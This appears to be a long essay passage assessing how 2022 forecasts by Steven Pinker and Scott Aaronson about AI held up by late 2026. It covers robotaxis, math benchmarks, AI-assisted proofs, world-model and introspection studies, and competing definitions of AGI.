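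An accident of this kind happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. This fits Aaronson's forecast, though imperfectly, because regulators also accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, so they had reason to distrust the company as well as the car.

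Public fear of self-driving cars has remained high. In an early 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 61% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in one, and 13% said they would trust one. Yet Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. Fear and regulation haven't prevented adoption, though they have slowed it in some places and ended one company's service.

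### Cancer and new hypotheses

In the same July exchange on Aaronson's blog, Pinker was certain that nobody would cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. Nobody has, and nobody could, because there are nowhere near that many diseases and most cancers have no cure to include in the training data. His forecast is therefore safe, but it works as an argument only if AI can't contribute to medicine in any other way.

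Researchers at Google and Yale tried another approach in 2025. They trained C2S-Scale, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on records of which genes are active in individual cells, written out as text. They wanted a drug that makes tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal is already present. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and picked out silmitasertib, which researchers had not previously linked to this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, silmitasertib combined with a low dose of the signalling protein interferon increased the markers that immune cells detect by about 50%.

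This slightly supports Aaronson, whose list for the end of the decade included original scientific hypotheses, because the prediction was new and held up in a first test. But people chose the question and designed the search, and a result in cultured cells is very far from a treatment. The remaining steps are the trials that Pinker said would limit how fast science can move.

### Models of the world and of themselves

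In his list, Aaronson also asked whether language models would develop "effective representations of the outside world and of themselves". Researchers can now test this experimentally instead of inferring the answer from the models' blunders.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained a second program to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. This program was right nearly every time. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. The network had therefore learned an internal representation of the board from the moves alone, and used it to make its predictions.

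Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a less reassuring result with a real city. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, and the networks learned to give valid routes almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained impossible streets, some of which ran over others. Closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random wandering formed more accurate maps than those trained on sensible journeys, presumably because the wandering covered streets that taxi drivers avoid.

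These networks were small and were each trained on only one subject, so neither result applies directly to a model like GPT-6 Astra. But together they undermine an assumption in the 2022 debate that a network either has a world model or doesn't. The taxi network had a world model that worked well enough for ordinary journeys but failed when something changed. GPT-3 failed similarly when someone added grape juice to a familiar story.

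The evidence about self-knowledge is thinner. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as "bread". He then added the pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It often did this before the concept had affected its text, so in those cases it couldn't have got the answer by reading its own output. It reported no injected thoughts in the trials where he had added nothing. The success rate is poor, and the study comes from the company that makes the model, but it measures something people could only argue about in 2022.

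### Olympiad problems and FrontierMath

In July 2022, Aaronson said that language models couldn't yet do olympiad mathematics, as part of his argument that they were learning the subject in the human order. He gave no date for when they would succeed. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The competition's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Neither model solved the last problem, about covering a large grid with rectangular tiles, though some of the teenage contestants did.

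Olympiad problems need only school mathematics and a few hours. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is much more demanding, and the problems in its hardest section, Tier 4, are meant to resemble research. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

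The two scores aren't from exactly the same test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Some early failures may have been due to wrong official answers, which could explain a few points of the rise of more than 90. A bigger limitation is that the problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so a model can score without a complete proof. Someone also had to know each answer beforehand.

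### A lemma from GPT-5

Aaronson's *The QMA Singularity*, from September 2025, described his first paper in which a key step of the main proof came from AI. The paper is about QMA, a class of problems in which a powerful but untrustworthy wizard, Merlin, sends a quantum state to Arthur, who checks it with a quantum computer. Some state makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3 if the correct answer is yes, and no state makes him accept with probability above 1/3 if the answer is no. An old question is whether one can always raise the 2/3 to exactly 1.

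Earlier that year, Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen had shown how to bring it extraordinarily close. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that nobody could do better by treating Arthur's procedure as a black box. They were working with a matrix E(θ), a table of numbers that changed with a quantity θ. (A matrix's eigenvalues measure how much it stretches things in certain directions.) They had to show that its largest eigenvalue couldn't start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1.

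GPT-5's first answer came after five minutes and was confident and wrong. Aaronson explained why, and after several more rounds, within half an hour, it suggested looking at

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ))

Each eigenvalue contributes one term to the sum. An eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes 2, one of 0.999 contributes 1,000, and one of 0.999999 contributes a million, so the sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue is close to 1. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials in θ whose degree Aaronson and Witteveen could control, and mathematicians know a lot about how such ratios can behave. Aaronson and Witteveen could check the step without help from AI.

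Aaronson thought they would have solved the problem on their own in a week or two. He would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it, and he had got much worse results from reasoning models a year before. But readers pointed out that similar expressions are common in the study of random matrices, so GPT-5 may well have seen one in training. Aaronson said the idea "should have" been obvious to him. A commenter, Phillip Harris, then proposed using the determinant of I − E instead. This is the product of 1 − λᵢ over all the eigenvalues λᵢ, so it shrinks towards zero when an eigenvalue approaches 1. Aaronson thought this simplified the argument and solved one of the paper's open problems.

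The episode is modest evidence that GPT-5 can do original mathematics. It found the right tool for a new problem but probably didn't invent the tool, and it needed an expert to reject its mistakes. Another commenter, Sam Hopkins, reported that his sessions usually ended in mathematical arguments with hidden errors that took a long time to find. This is a serious problem, because a false proof that looks right can waste more time than getting no proof at all.

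### 722 manuscripts

A year later, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, TNW reported. They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects and a result about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, a question closely tied to the Riemann hypothesis.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. That makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, and mathematicians need far longer than a few weeks to referee hundreds of papers. It is too early to say how many of the results are correct, new and interesting.

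Aaronson's question about original proofs was nevertheless answered more than three years before his deadline. He had introduced proofs and hypotheses with "or even", as if they were the most ambitious items on his list, but they came sooner than the more modest ability to reject false premises reliably.

One of his supporting claims now looks wrong. In June 2022, he wrote that AI was "basically already up against" the limit of human training data. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. Other models generated part of that text, but far more human writing was available than he thought.

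### Forecasts and Pinker's concept of intelligence

Pinker's doubts about particular tasks are separate from his claim that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms with no common "wonder stuff". No single success can refute that claim. A self-driving car, for example, was the first item on his list of gadgets worth building, but a Waymo car can't do an unrelated task such as proving a theorem. Pinker had also said that progress in driving came from engineering aimed directly at driving, which fairly describes Waymo's use of special sensors and detailed maps.

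His forecasts matter to the claim where he used them as premises. He had cited the lack of users as a sign that GPT-3 couldn't deal with intentions, and that evidence is gone. He also estimated the difficulty of everything by multiplying the difficulty of driving across all the other tasks. Waymo's success shows that driving was achievable, but not how much of the work engineers could reuse for the next task.

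Researchers at Waymo have begun to study something closer to that question. In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang, Xu and colleagues built an experimental driving system on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Training it jointly to plan a route, detect objects and map the road improved its performance on all three, as one would expect if the tasks use some of the same computations. But all three are parts of driving. The system was also slow, handled only a few camera images at a time and couldn't use the laser sensors that Waymo's taxis rely on.

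Aaronson's successes have the same limit, because proofs, taxi rides and a promising cancer drug are consistent with either a single growing ability or a longer list of gadgets.

| Statement in 2022 | How firmly | State of things in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker: no one uses GPT-3 for email, articles or legal briefs | Flat statement about the present | Too strong in 2022, especially for email; false of its successors |
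| Pinker: each larger model probably won't avoid the last one's blunders | "Perhaps, though I doubt it" | Right if every blunder must go; wrong about most published ones |
| Pinker: AI that drives better than people is "years if not decades away" | Tentative | Years, for taxis in mapped cities; still open for driving anywhere |
| Pinker: training on diseases and their cures won't cure cancer | Certain | Nobody has tried; AI has helped in other ways, but there is no general cure |
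| Aaronson: Waymo is very near human safety | Hedged; based on incomplete data | Supported: 82% fewer injury crashes over 220.6 million miles |
| Aaronson: regulation and fear will slow self-driving cars | Confident of delay, unsure about prevention | Partly right; Cruise closed while Waymo grew quickly |
| Aaronson: by 2030 we will know whether models represent the world and themselves | Clarity "virtually guaranteed"; no answer predicted | On course; partial world models, weak evidence of self-knowledge |
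| Aaronson: the same for absurd premises and self-contradiction | As above | On course; GPT-5 accepted 29% of false theorems in 2025 |
| Aaronson: the same for original proofs and hypotheses | As above | Yes for proofs, with many still unrefereed; early successes for hypotheses |
| Aaronson: olympiad problems come next | Implied, with no date | Gold-medal scores in 2025 |
| Aaronson: training data are nearly used up | Confident | Wrong by a factor of at least tens |

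## After ChatGPT: how the two positions were restated

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational version of its GPT models, in November 2022, four months after the second exchange. Pinker tried it and was impressed. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he admitted that he would not have guessed that a system built on statistical patterns in text could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. It wrote relevant, well-organised prose without the explicit goals or stored facts that people might have thought necessary. He still denied that it understood the world.

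For 25 years, Pinker had begun his introductory psychology course by showing that the best AI lacked common sense. He was afraid that ChatGPT would spoil the lecture, but it didn't. When he asked whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, ChatGPT replied that nobody had specified this. Pinker thought it had not been trained on any text stating outright that people live continuously. The example resembles Davis's question about the dead cow and has the same weakness, because nobody knows how many questions ChatGPT would have answered correctly. But Pinker's forecast was more careful than in 2022, as he now expected human feedback to make such blunders rarer but never eliminate them.

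Pinker's view of general intelligence hardly changed. He called AGI "incoherent, like a 'general machine' is incoherent", brought up Superman again and repeated that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds. But a computer is a general machine in Turing's sense, and Aaronson had used it as his main counterexample the previous July. Pinker may have meant a machine that could do every physical job, which nobody has built, but that idea isn't contradictory.

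He added a forecast that people will "probably always" have devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others. This is a stronger claim than his 2022 doubts, because a single machine that beat people at everything would refute it. Nobody had built such a machine by late 2026.

### Diminishing returns and a change of intuition

Later in 2023, the political writer Richard Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker. It began with an article in which Hanania argued that intelligence has diminishing returns. He suggested to Pinker that arguments about g had led people to imagine intelligence as one real thing, on a scale that runs across species and machines. Pinker complained that people treat intelligence as a "magical potion".

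Pinker's and Hanania's arguments are less compatible than they seem. Hanania's claim that intelligence has diminishing returns assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be increased, which Pinker denies. Pinker can still use Hanania's argument to say that even if intelligence were a single quantity, a huge amount of it would not bring unlimited power.

Pinker also objected that people who fear AI reason through a long chain of doubtful assumptions, so their ignorance multiplies at each step. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe but a weaker reason to ignore the subject, because five steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, still have a 33% chance of all being true.

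By September 2025, Pinker had conceded more about language models. In the *Conversations with Tyler* episode "Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment," he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the models had changed his intuitions because they could do more than he would have guessed from their design. He added that his intuitions might be useless for networks with hundreds of billions of parameters.

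Pinker saw two possible explanations for the models' abilities. Linguists and psychologists might have been wrong to think that minds need rules, propositions and mental models. Or the models might do something human-like in a very different way, by exploiting the enormous amount of text people have written. He leaned towards the second explanation, partly because the models still make things up. He also noted that a child would need 30,000 years to hear as much text as the models were trained on, whereas children speak after two years.

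His figure is far too low for recent models. He told the Gazette that he assumed three words a second for eight hours a day. At that rate, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen3 would take more than 800,000 years. This strengthens his case that models and children learn differently, but it doesn't show that children learn with rules and propositions, since a brain could also be a statistical learner with better built-in assumptions and much richer experience.

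Cowen asked Pinker whether it discouraged him that linguistics had contributed so little to these models. Pinker said it did, but he thought their design implicitly included some insights from linguistics. For example, many layers allow a network to represent abstract patterns, and attention connects words that are far apart. He had a hunch that building in more linguistics would save electricity and chips. In 2022, he had suggested that a model might need extra mechanisms to do what people find easy, whereas now he was suggesting that such mechanisms might make it cheaper.

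Pinker therefore changed his mind about how much training on text can achieve. He did not, in either interview, take back what he had said about general intelligence.

### Aaronson's later posts

Aaronson had himself admitted in June 2022, in the comments under the first post, that he had failed to foresee the success of deep learning. In his March 2023 post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?*, he scorned people who had confidently declared that some achievement was beyond AI, or that it was incoherent even to ask for it. The second description fits Pinker.

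Aaronson remained unsure where AI would lead. In April 2023, he and Boaz Barak described five possible futures. In the first, which they called AI-Fizzle, AI stops advancing before it transforms the world. In two others, civilisation continues in a recognisable form, changed for the better in one and for the worse in the other. In the last two, AI either replaces civilisation with something like a paradise or destroys humanity. His 2022 argument is compatible with all five, because it concerned only what is possible.

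In February 2024, Aaronson posted a talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, in which he proposed a more general claim. Given enough examples of play, AI built with existing methods would match or beat the best humans within years at any contest with reasonably objective rules, unless the contest was designed specifically to tell people from machines.

This claim is bolder than anything Aaronson had said against Pinker, when he didn't know whether adjusting the existing methods would be enough. It also doesn't mention general intelligence, so Pinker's objections to that concept don't apply. But its conditions exclude many tasks, including Pinker's example of curing cancer, which has too few known cures to learn from. Aaronson also said that objective contests might not cover everything people care about. He wondered whether people might remain special because each exists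 only once, while an AI can be copied, backed up and run again.

Aaronson's confidence in existing methods had already changed when GPT-5 supplied a step in one of his proofs, but he did not change his mind about whether superintelligence is possible.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers had much the same argument in public. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are under the illusion that their intelligence is general. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

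Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but he thought a general system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He regarded human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, and therefore "extremely general". People play chess imperfectly, but he was more impressed that they had invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

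The last point is Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 argument about the savanna and the moon, which is still hard to answer. The appeal to Turing machines is weaker. With unlimited storage, a cheap home computer can also run any program, but someone has to write the program first. Hassabis was talking about learning, which would remove that need, but taken literally his claim is too strong. For any learner that is itself a program, another program can produce a sequence that contradicts every prediction the learner makes.

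LeCun and his co-authors answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argued that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention allow it to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, sixty yes-or-no questions have 2^60 possible combinations of answers. A rule that assigns yes or no to every combination usually takes that many bits to write down, which is more than 10,000 bits for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections.

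But nearly all of those rules have no pattern, so this is the No Free Lunch theorem again. Aaronson's reply still works, because failing at problems without structure doesn't make a mind narrow in any way that matters.

LeCun agrees with Pinker less than he seems to. He said that intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan. Pinker doubted that very different tasks share a single process like this. LeCun also takes human weakness at chess as a sign of how far machines can surpass people, which was Aaronson's point about the room for intelligence above the human level. LeCun is sceptical about general intelligence but not about superintelligence, whereas in 2022 the two kinds of scepticism had gone together.

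The quarrel over the concept also had little effect on the two men's view of current technology. Fortune (2026) reported that a month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it. Hassabis was more optimistic later, after LeCun had moved to AMI Labs, and said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Decoder. LeCun still denied that language models were intelligent. In his view, someone shows intelligence by solving a new problem without prior training, a stricter version of Chollet's criterion.

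### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to drop AGI as their goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure of such a system is how quickly it learns a new skill.

Much of their case resembles Pinker's. They argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, because a specialist can devote all its resources to one job. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has practically none for each. This argument assumes that work on one task contributes little to the others. They acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, as it did in Waymo's driving experiments, and can do harm when the tasks compete.

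Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", but their goal is very close to Aaronson's. They want a learner that can master anything people do, and his "zafflegak" would also outperform people at everything and learn new tasks quickly. The skills their learner acquires would be specialised, but its ability to learn would be broad. Andrew Gauthier had made the same distinction between a strategy and the player who works it out.

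They expected people to call this a quarrel about words, and replied that words matter when they define a field's goal. A goal that refers only to humans leaves out tasks no human can do, and it may encourage engineers to imitate people unnecessarily. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but it doesn't make the goal less general.

Measuring how fast a system learns is better than counting its skills, because a developer can't prepare a system for a task that nobody has invented yet. But an average speed still depends on the choice of tasks. If one system learns protein folding in a day and laundry in a month, and another needs a week for each, which one adapts faster depends on how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of a useful task to others. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI partly because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks,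 but "any task humans can do" is also an endless list.

They also repeat LeCun's argument that a language model's errors grow exponentially with the length of its text. This argument, like Barak's calculation for a twenty-step task, assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often can.

### Levels of AGI

Other researchers tried to supply the definition Pinker had found missing. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed grading systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, a "Virtuoso" matches the 99th percentile, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone.

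Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the table. In that part, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is superhuman but narrow, and nobody has yet achieved Competent AGI. According to METR, ChatGPT and Gemini counted only as "Emerging AGI" because they covered many subjects but were below the median skilled person in most of them.

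This removes the circularity Pinker complained of, since people can check whether a system is "better than 99% of skilled adults" at any given task. It is also consistent with his point that performance is always relative to a task. The remaining difficulty is in the general column, where someone has to decide which tasks a system must be able to do.

### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) filled in that list. Marcus was one of its 33 co-authors. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its ten categories of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by finding groups of mental tests on which people's scores vary together. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

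| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability covers several narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning includes deduction, planning and working out what other people believe. Storing memories includes recalling the end of a story the user shared the day before. Anyone can grade by hand, and different graders may reach different totals.

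GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its total is higher however the abilities are weighted. How far either model is from AGI is much less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower. If that comparison is right, the ability scores shouldn't simply be added up. A score based on the weakest ability would be zero for both models, because neither could store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

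The ten-part scheme answers Pinker's charge that AGI has only circular or mystical definitions. It is also consistent with much of his description of intelligence as a collection of abilities. But a list of results can't settle whether one mechanism could produce all of those abilities.

A machine's abilities also may not divide in the same places as a person's. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when developers give a model a very long context to make up for its lack of long-term memory, or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Relying on notes would suggest a poor memory in a person, but the distinction between notes and memory may matter less for a machine that can search its notes instantly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue, however, that long contexts are expensive and fail on work that takes weeks.

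### A profile without a total

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The choice can matter a great deal, as when GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from a different harness.

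Their framework, also from Google DeepMind, lists a different set of ten faculties. It lists attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) separately, but omits speed because it depends partly on hardware. Testers would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and report its percentile on each faculty, with no total score. Shane Legg, whose 2007 formula gave every agent a single number, is a co-author. The published profiles are of imaginary systems because good tests of several faculties don't yet exist.

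One of those imaginary systems is above the human median on all ten faculties. That is a demanding standard, even though it sounds like a description of an ordinary person. If people's scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one in a thousand would be. A machine that met the standard would have a more even profile than most of the people it was compared with.

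Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do rather than how it does it, so their framework can't supply the mechanism Pinker asked for. They expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have faculties people lack.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of AGI definitions, praises Hendrycks and colleagues for using well-tested measures and naming a precise comparison group. It objects that they don't say whether a system that performs only when prompted counts as AGI. Pinker presumably wouldn't object to such a system, since he thought goals always come from outside the system.

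A broader criticism is that whoever chooses the list of abilities also decides which kinds of work matter. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, for example, so a machine could score 100% and still be unable to empty a dishwasher, one of the jobs Pinker thought worth building a gadget for. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) examines the assumptions behind definitions of AGI and places the DeepMind levels among those that seem neutral at first.
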